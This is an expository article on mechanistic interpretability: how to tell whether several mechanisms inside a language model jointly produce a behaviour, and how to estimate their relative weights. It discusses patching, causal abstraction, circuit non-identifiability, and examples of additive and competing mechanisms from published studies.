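# Coexisting mechanisms behind a language model's behaviour, and how to estimate their relative weights

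## What counts as a mechanism inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that studies the computations inside such a network to explain its outputs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) give the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A capable model answers "Ann". It might find the name by position, since "Ann" and "pie" are both in the second clause. It might also use a link between Ann and pie that holds wherever the two appear in the list. Both methods give the same answer, and a model could use either or both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use a mixture in longer lists.

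Mechanisms coexist when each influences the same behaviour. A mechanism's relative weight is the part of that behaviour that a stated measure attributes to it. The weights matter because a behaviour that depends mostly on a shallow cue fails when the cue changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request because it detects that the request is toxic. Such a model is more likely to refuse correctly in new cases than one that reacts to the mere mention of a demographic group.

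### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. After the question about pie, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and this score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

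Suppose "Ann" and "Pete" were the only candidates, with logits of 5 and 3. Softmax would give Ann about 88% and Pete about 12%. Logits of 15 and 13 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often measure a behaviour as the gap between two logits. A behaviour here is a regular pattern in the outputs on a defined set of inputs, such as all questions of the form "Who loves X?" after a list.

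Between the text and the logits lies the hidden state, a long vector of numbers that the model keeps for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how it grows. It begins as a stored vector for the token itself. Each layer then adds two contributions, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward block:

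h′ = h + Attention(h)
new h = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The final hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components added, so we can ask how much each one contributed. The model also rescales the hidden state at each layer, which complicates the sum slightly. For a fixed input, the rescaling only reweights the contributions, but the weights can differ between inputs.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the key at every position up to and including that one, and converts the matches into weights with a softmax. It then uses these weights to combine information from those positions and adds the result to the current position. In the example, a head could place most of its weight on "Ann" and bring information about that name to the final token, where the model predicts the answer.

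Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model processes "Ann", it has not yet processed "pie", so the hidden state at "Ann" cannot contain "pie". The model therefore cannot use a direct look-up, which would find the name that carries the label "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the model must instead use "pie" to retrieve a pointer to "Ann" in an earlier step, then follow the pointer in a later one. They call this the reflexive mechanism. They call the direct look-up the lexical mechanism, which can work for a question such as "What does Ann love?", where the answer, "pie", comes after the query word, "Ann", in the text.

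Feed-forward blocks process each position separately. A block expands the hidden state into a much larger set of units, or neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. Many neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated.

Researchers have therefore looked for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that they train on recorded internal states of the model, such as its hidden states. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each state h as a sum of a few of them:

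h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

D is the dictionary, and z lists how strongly each entry is active. The entries are features, and researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to names of people, another to questions. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are a learned description of the hidden state and not a part of the model. Barez and colleagues also report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random start. That is reason enough for some caution about any claim that rests on one named feature.

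### Components and mechanisms

A mechanism is a causal process inside the model by which some property of the input influences the output. None of these parts is a mechanism by itself. A mechanism can involve several components, each of which can also be part of other mechanisms.

In a well-studied case, two attention heads in a small two-layer model together predict C after the sequence A B C A B. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. The second head, operating at the second B, attends to that position and raises the logit of C. Neither head produces the behaviour alone. They are successive steps in one mechanism, so they should not be counted as two coexisting mechanisms.

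Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from input to output, while Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly for the organisation of internal states and transformations that produces a behaviour. The causal definition is more useful for estimating weights because it ties each mechanism to an effect that an experimenter can measure. It also rules out the common shortcut of treating information found in the hidden state as sufficient evidence of a mechanism. For example, if a researcher trains a small classifier, known as a probe, to read the clause number off the hidden state, its success shows that the number is present there but does not establish that the model uses it.

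### Patching and ablation

To find out what the model does use, researchers change an internal state and watch the output. The main technique is patching, also called an interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which runs as follows on the example:

1. Take the original input: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"
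2. Build a counterfactual input that differs in the property under study. Swapping the clauses gives "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?" The answer is still Ann, but she now comes first.
3. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save the hidden state at the final token after a chosen layer.
4. Run the model on the original input, overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
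5. Compare the logits of "Ann" and "Pete" with those from an undisturbed run, then repeat for other layers and components.

If the copied state carries the instruction "first clause", the later layers will read from the first clause of the original, and the model will answer "Pete". If it carries a pointer to Ann, the answer will stay "Ann". The answer will also stay "Ann" if the copied state does not affect the answer, so an unchanged answer is not enough to show that the state carries a pointer.

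A third clause removes the ambiguity. Suppose the original is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?" and the counterfactual is "Tim loves pie, Ann loves jam, Pete loves tea. Who loves pie?" After a state from the counterfactual is patched into the original, the model should answer "Pete" if the state encodes position, "Tim" if it encodes the pointer, and "Ann" if it is irrelevant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues design their inputs so that each mechanism predicts a different answer, and their illustration uses a fourth clause to include the lexical mechanism. The choice of layer also matters, because a state copied too late already contains the answer, and the model would then output "Tim" regardless of which mechanism produced it.

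The size of the change is called the indirect effect:

effect = m(normal run) − m(patched run)

Here m is any measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Ann" minus the logit of "Pete". If that difference is 2 in the normal run and −1 after patching, the effect is 3.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. In the example, a researcher might set the output of one attention head at the final token to zero and see whether the logit of "Ann" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. The head might carry the fact that the text is in English, that the question calls for a name, or which name it calls for, and both zero and the average remove all of this at once. Patching from a well-chosen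 counterfactual input changes one property and holds the others fixed. It also tends to leave the network in a less unnatural state than ablation does.

The direction of patching also matters. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour breaks without that state. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron alone brings it back, because the neuron's restored value already includes the effect of the head's output. A researcher who ran only the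 restoring test would credit everything to the neuron. Results from either test apply to the kind of inputs used in the experiment and may not extend to others.

### Causal models and interchange intervention accuracy

Patching can show that a state matters. To describe what the state represents, researchers write a causal model, a small explicit algorithm that serves as a hypothesis about the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant.

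Two short causal models describe the example. The positional model has one intermediate variable, P, which is the number of the clause that contains the queried food, and it outputs the name in clause P. The pointer model has an intermediate variable, R, which is the person the question asks for, and it outputs R if that name appears in the text. The two models always give the same output on ordinary inputs and differ only under intervention, when the experimenter sets P or R to the value it would have had on the counterfactual input.

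Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well a causal model fits the network. The researcher pairs a variable in the causal model with a place in the network, performs the same swap in both, and checks whether the outputs match. The accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which they do. In principle it covers every ordered pair of inputs, but for real language models researchers have to use a sample of pairs.

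A toy case from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, explains why this is a stricter test than checking answers. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden units:

unit 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
unit 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.50 × second input

The network outputs "true" when the units sum to more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and well below 1 otherwise, so the network gets all four cases right. The natural causal model has one variable for each input and joins them with AND. If we run the network on (0, 1) but take unit 1 from a run on (1, 0), both variables in the causal model are 1 and it outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and it outputs "false". This happens because each unit also holds a little of the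 other input, and the sum exceeds 1 only when those small contributions are included. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way, so the causal model's accuracy is 81.25% even though the network is correct on every ordinary input.

Perfect accuracy is rare in networks trained on complex tasks, so in practice the score measures how well the causal model approximates the network. Faithfulness in this sense, which matters most here, is how closely an explanation's predictions match the network's behaviour when the researcher intervenes on both. Mueller and colleagues call it counterfactual faithfulness, to distinguish it from the looser question of whether a set of components reproduces the original behaviour.

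The score has limits even as a measure of fit. If the researcher reduces the output to the most probable token, the score ignores a mechanism that raises the logit of "Tim" without making it the top token, although that mechanism's weight is not zero. Comparing whole probability distributions avoids this problem. A high score also doesn't rule out another causal model that fits equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) addresses this problem, known as identifiability.

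### Training history and stated reasons

"Why did the model answer Ann?" has at least two other kinds of answer. One refers to training, which included many texts where a question follows a list of facts, and which rewarded the right continuation. Training-data attribution methods aim to identify the examples responsible. Barez and colleagues do not count these methods as mechanistic, because they attribute the behaviour to the data without explaining the internal computation. The same training history might have produced a positional mechanism, a pointer, or both.

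When asked to explain its answer, the model may also give a reason, such as the text's statement that Ann loves pie. This reason is true and justifies the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model located Ann by position or by a pointer. All three explanations can be correct together: the training data made the behaviour useful to learn, one or more mechanisms carry it out, and the stated reason justifies the answer.

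A model's stated reason for its behaviour is at most a hypothesis about the mechanism, and patching can test it. Models seem to have some access to their own internal states, but this access appears unreliable in general. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their hidden states. Their survey also cites a study in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at judging that of other models.

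## Two mechanisms, or one mechanism described twice

Several explanations of an answer can fit the evidence even if only one mechanism produced the answer. For the earlier example, "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", one researcher might write that the model follows a pointer from "pie" to Ann. Another might write that one attention head retrieves the pointer and a head in a later layer uses it to fetch the name. These describe one mechanism at two levels of detail, so it makes no sense to ask which description contributes more.

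Now suppose that one researcher proposes the pointer, another proposes position, and nobody has yet run an experiment for which these rival explanations predict different results. The researchers might be 70% confident in the pointer, but that figure is a degree of belief, not an estimate of how much of the behaviour the pointer produces.

The model may also use both the pointer and position. This is the only case in which two mechanisms coexist and there is a relative weight to estimate.

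An explanation is identifiable if a method's evidence singles it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* defines two explanations as conflicting when they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Descriptions at different levels of detail do not conflict in this sense.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

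Méloux and colleagues, who wrote that paper, trained networks small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms do this, for example:

(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas give the same output on all four inputs but compute different intermediate values. On the input (1, 1), both bracketed terms are 1 in the upper formula and 0 in the lower one.

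One of the two usual ways to explain a model's behaviour is to find a circuit first, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

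Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. The explanation of the network was therefore not unique: several circuits did the task, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network, and one algorithm matched it in several places.

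Two different algorithms can both score perfectly on a causal test because each is placed on its own set of neurons and tested with its own swaps. If two placements do cover the same swap, both must predict the same output to score perfectly. The test therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations, even though they disagree about what the network computes.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low because the search left out the largest circuits. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but still many. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

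### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it, and several explanations can meet that standard. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

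They doubt that a preference for simplicity will provide a single explanation for those who want one. It would be strange to reject an entirely different account of a network because it uses one more neuron, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments anyway. They suggest stricter criteria instead. An explanation could be required to account for all of the network's internal states, with a causal justification for anything it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

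*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a higher standard by defining mechanistic explanations as causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning they describe what is really in the network. An explanation that isn't ontic may be a useful rule of thumb, but it may not closely match the network itself.

The pragmatic view is reasonable for many purposes, but it is too weak for estimating weights. A weight is the share of the behaviour that a process produces, so the process has to exist. Dividing the XOR network's behaviour among 45,543 explanations would be meaningless, since most of them are different interpretations of the same few neurons.

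### What an unrestricted mapping allows

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need an alignment map, which specifies where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network's hidden state. The simplest map assigns variables to neurons. A linear map, which is more common, rotates the hidden state so that each variable lies along a few of the new axes. The experimenter then swaps the values on those axes and rotates the state back.

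Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The hidden state at every layer still determines the input exactly.
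- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions hold, at least approximately, for real language models.

The second condition helps explain why the result is true. If the hidden state determines the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and choose a new state that makes the later layers output whatever the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that is attributed to the network.

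Their experiments used Pythia, a family of small language models released in 2023, and a standard task in which the model completes a text such as "Ann and Pete found a pie. Pete gave it to" with the name of the other person. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a complex non-linear map, a Pythia model of 410 million parameters matched the algorithm almost perfectly before training and at every stage of it, even though the model only started to do the task after about 3,000 training steps.

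A linear map gave more sensible results, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when we have reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly, but they have no general rule for other cases. They also warn that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

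They also found that the non-linear map failed on names it had not seen in training. This suggests that anyone who claims to have found two mechanisms should restrict the map in advance, test it on new names, and check that it fails on an untrained network.

### Different circuits for the same task

Results from networks with a handful of neurons may not apply to language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, note that Méloux and colleagues used simple models and tasks, and a different notion of circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) both find many circuits for a single task in language models. The two papers share an author, but their interpretations of this finding are nearly opposite.

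Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were in a fixed copying task, where the model should predict D after A B C D … A B C. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. Their method removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a counterfactual input hardly changes the output.

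The circuits for rare and common words differed in structure. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. This gap was small but statistically reliable, and in most of the models the circuits for rarer words were larger. Someone who looked only at structure could have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

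Two further tests suggest instead that the bands use the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. They also copied the hidden state at the final token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well. These tests compare connections between components, so they could miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

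Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, a model from 2019, for circuits that were as different as possible, using the same name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues. After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for reusing its connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the combined total, counting shared ones once. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation.

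I would not accept that conclusion on this evidence.

If the circuits were independent, each should still work when the other is removed. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names. The low overlap is also misleading, because 20 circuits had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. A small shared part may therefore account for most of the circuits' accuracy.

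Their own theory suggests that the full model could still be performing one widely distributed computation. Components add their contributions to the hidden state, and the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one, so many different subsets of contributions can be enough to produce it. The alternative circuits also become more alike when they have to meet a stricter test. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to get the name right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

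Some of Chen and colleagues' evidence does suggest that parts of the model can replace one another, though counting circuits does not show how many mechanisms there are. Three connections together got 86.7% of the names right. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. When they split the task by the order of the names, they also found working circuits that used none of the three (a later section describes how circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of a task). Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise leave open whether their models contain several parallel routes.

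### Testing for coexistence by diverging predictions

A better test is to find inputs on which the proposed mechanisms predict different outputs, intervene, and see whether each prediction appears. The argument from such an experiment to coexistence has five premises:

1. Each hypothesis is explicit enough to predict the output after the intervention.
2. The predictions differ from each other, and from the output to expect if the altered state has no effect.
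3. The intervention changes what the experimenter means to change and little else.
4. Each predicted output appears more often, or gains more probability, than a suitable baseline.
5. No single mechanism would produce the same mixture of outputs.

The three-clause example from the previous section, "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea", satisfies the first two premises because, after patching, position predicts "Pete", the pointer predicts "Tim", and the answer stays "Ann" if the patched state has no effect. Suppose that over 100 prompts of this form, the model gives the name predicted by position 60 times, the one predicted by the pointer 35 times, and the original answer 5 times, a split that neither mechanism alone predicts.

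The findings of Sutter and colleagues bear on the third premise, because a flexible map can create the effect it is supposed to detect. An intervention can also activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Copying a whole hidden state from a real prompt requires no learned map, but it can still combine states that would not normally occur together.

To test the fourth premise, the experimenter can add another clause with a name that neither hypothesis predicts. If the model answers "Tim" no more often than that name, the test provides no evidence for the pointer. Comparing logits as well as top answers reduces the risk of missing a weaker mechanism.

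The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. A positional mechanism might be imprecise, for example, and sometimes read from the wrong clause. It should then read from the second clause, which contains Ann, more often than from the third, which contains Tim. The invented counts, 5 for Ann and 35 for Tim, are evidence against that explanation. Repeating the experiment with the clauses in other orders would test it further.

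This approach also avoids a weakness of ablation. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it had no role. When the mechanisms promote different names, neither can mask the other's effect in this way. A negative result still applies only to the layer and prompts tested, because the mechanism may act elsewhere.

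Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a related test where they knew the answer. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the network should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different correct answers.

Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but left the memorised rule intact, while removing the feed-forward blocks had the opposite effect. The circuits for the two rules then failed the transfer test. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas connections specific to one frequency band had helped almost equally on all bands. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks built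 to have them. Mechanisms that compete in an ordinary language model may be harder to detect.

### When two mechanisms share components

Suppose a single attention head fetches the name in both cases. Its query contains the clause number and the pointer, and either can direct its attention to Ann. Ablating the head removes both mechanisms, and a circuit search finds the same connections for both. There is some evidence that heads can work this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which the same head in the name-completion task carried different signals for different prompt templates but kept the same overall role.

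Position and the pointer depend on different properties of the input, so they can count as two mechanisms even if the same components carry out both. Likewise, two circuits that share few connections can belong to one mechanism if they depend on the same properties.

Testing with diverging predictions still works in this case. The experimenter patches the hidden state at the final token just before the head reads it. The copied state contains both "first clause" and the pointer to Tim, which lead to different names in the original prompt. If the logits of "Pete" and "Tim" both rise above the baseline, both kinds of information influence the answer. The experimenter does not need to know where the hidden state stores each kind.

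Changing one without the other is more difficult. Suppose that the later layers read position along one direction in the hidden state and the pointer along another, with an angle θ between them. If the experimenter moves the state along the position direction, then

change in pointer reading = cos θ × change in position reading

If cos θ is 0.3, a change of 1 in the position reading also changes the pointer reading by 0.3. An intervention on position could then look like evidence for the pointer. A counterfactual that changes the position but keeps the pointer the same can check for this, because any change in the pointer reading must then be leakage from position. A later section covers pronoun choice, where researchers have measured this kind of overlap.

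As with any patching, the experimenter also has to intervene early enough, at a layer where the clause number and the pointer can still lead to different answers. If no input or intervention at any layer could make the two hypotheses predict different outputs, there would be no separate effects to weigh, and it would be best to treat them as two descriptions of one mechanism. In practice, researchers can try only some of the possible interventions, so they can usually conclude only that they have not yet separated the two hypotheses.

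## How several mechanisms combine in one answer

Two mechanisms that influence the same answer can combine in four ways. They add when both raise the answer's logit. They compete when one raises it and the other lowers it or raises the logit of a different answer. They are redundant when either is enough to produce the answer, so removing one changes little. They switch when the input determines which one acts.

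The invented numbers below show the difference. Each is the gap between the logits of the right answer and its closest rival.

| Way of combining | Neither active | First only | Second only | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Competing | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Backing up | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switching, on one kind of input | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Switching, on another kind of input | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

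Competing is addition with opposite signs, since the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones (4 − 3 = 1). In backing up, however, the separate effects sum to 8 but the joint effect is only 4, which gives an interaction of −4. Switching takes two rows because each mechanism's effect depends on the kind of input.

### Adding: facts and sums

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how language models, mainly a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". This prompt contains two clues. The subject, the Colosseum, is linked to Italy, Rome and other things, while the relation, "is in the country of", fits Italy, Spain and every other country, so Italy is the only answer that fits both.

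They call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components each directly raise the logit of the correct answer, independently of one another.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they favour different sets of tokens overall.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if a single component would not rank it first.

The second condition excludes a model that merely becomes more confident by adding two identical components.

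To measure the contributions, Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution. The step from the final hidden state to the logits is approximately linear, so they could convert each component's contribution to that state into logits of its own. They also split each attention head's contribution by the words it came from. If a head drew more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, they called it a subject head, and they defined relation heads the opposite way. They found four groups of components:

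- Subject heads raise facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads raise many countries without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation.
- Feed-forward blocks at the final token also raise many countries without favouring the right one.

Most of these mechanisms cannot do the task alone. A relation head has no information about the Colosseum, and a subject head may promote "Rome" when the correct answer is a country. Their summed output is more reliable because every group promotes the correct answer, but the groups promote different wrong answers.

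Chughtai and colleagues count four mechanisms but also describe these as two clusters of updates, one tied to the subject and one to the relation. If a mechanism is a causal process that starts from some property of the input, two is the better count. The mixed heads carry out both processes, and the feed-forward blocks seem to do much the same thing as the relation heads.

The evidence is limited to hand-written prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Direct logit attribution also misses a component's effects through later components. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make the two processes less independent.

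Their toy example makes the idea clearer. A network has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, or it could use two simpler tests:

score = 1 (if divisible by 2) + 1 (if divisible by 3) − 1.5

The network answers "yes" when the score is positive. The number 12 scores 0.5, 8 scores −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Neither test is enough alone, but adding them together always gives the right answer.

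A larger model appears to do ordinary addition in a similar way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another (a later section explains the method). For 36 + 59, they found two paths:

- The rough-size path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
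- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together they give 95. Neither path determines the answer alone, since several numbers are near 92 and many end in 5.

An example with invented logits shows how much combining the two paths helps. Suppose the possible answers are 0 to 99 and every logit starts at zero. The rough-size path adds 4 to each number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path adds 4 to each number ending in 5. With either path alone, softmax gives 95 a probability of about 9%, because nine other numbers have the same logit. With both, 95 has a logit of 8 and a probability of about 74%. The effects add in logits but not in probabilities, so a mechanism's apparent contribution depends on which one a researcher measures.

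Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit path on an academic citation whose year the model had to predict. The same feature for "6 plus 9" was active, because the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as the hypothesis predicts.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

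These results show that such paths can exist in a commercial model, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are a biased sample of successes.

### Competing: a known fact against a false statement

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that recalls the fact should answer "Apple", and one that copies from the prompt should answer "Google". They tested GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and a Pythia model (6.9 billion) on 10,000 prompts each.

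In GPT-2, copying won on 96% of the prompts. To locate the competition, Ortu and colleagues converted the output of every component at the final token into logits and calculated

difference = logit of the false answer − logit of the true answer

A positive difference means the component favours copying. The first five layers contributed almost nothing either way. In later layers, attention heads mattered more than feed-forward blocks, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect. Several strongly favoured "Google", while two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, supplied about 70% of the influence in the other direction.

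Those two heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". The competition in these heads is therefore between copying the false answer and suppressing that copying, not between copying and recall. The recalled fact benefits indirectly, when the false answer's logit falls.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five. In GPT-2, this raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%. They had tried four multipliers and kept the one that worked best, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect. Still, the GPT-2 intervention altered only two of the 33,264 attention values that they counted. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads instead reduced the true answer's share from 4.13%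 to 0.65%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and confirmed most of its main findings. They also found a flaw in the data. The original study was meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the data properly, strengthening the two heads raised the true answer's share from 5% to 46%, close to the original result.

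The result did not carry over well to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Copying still competed with factual recall, but changing the most influential heads raised the true answer's share only from 15% to 22%. Either the computation is spread more widely in that model, or this way of reading logits fails to identify the heads responsible.

The form of the prompt also mattered. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any change to its heads. Strengthening the two heads then nearly eliminated the false answer, but the model gave a third answer on more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts. This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying, because there should have been far fewer third answers if they promoted the fact.

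Treating "Apple" as a sign of recall has a further problem. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computing, and most of those products' names begin with the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so a model could produce the true answer by copying it from the product's name. In most other subject areas, the false answer still won after the intervention. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of competition between two answers than of competition between copying and memory.

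More recent work has found mechanisms competing in other tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study of syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. The model had a circuit that correctly judged an argument by its logical form. When the premises were implausible, mechanisms that respond to content outweighed this circuit, and the model misjudged the argument. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found several competing mechanisms for balancing parentheses in code.

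### Two routes to the same capital

The effects of the same two mechanisms can add on one input and compete on another. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In a two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, of the kind a model could learn by memorising similar sentences. Both paths favour the same answer, so their effects add on this prompt.

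To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut should have favoured Austin, but the two-step path outweighed it. This result does not show that the two-step path is stronger on the original prompt, because it may depend on how strongly the researchers activated the California features. Swaps to places that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

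Other studies suggest that the shortcut often matters more than this example implies. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when direct shortcuts are removed. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a single-layer network learned to answer two-step questions using a shortcut that only imitates step-by-step reasoning. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model took both steps.

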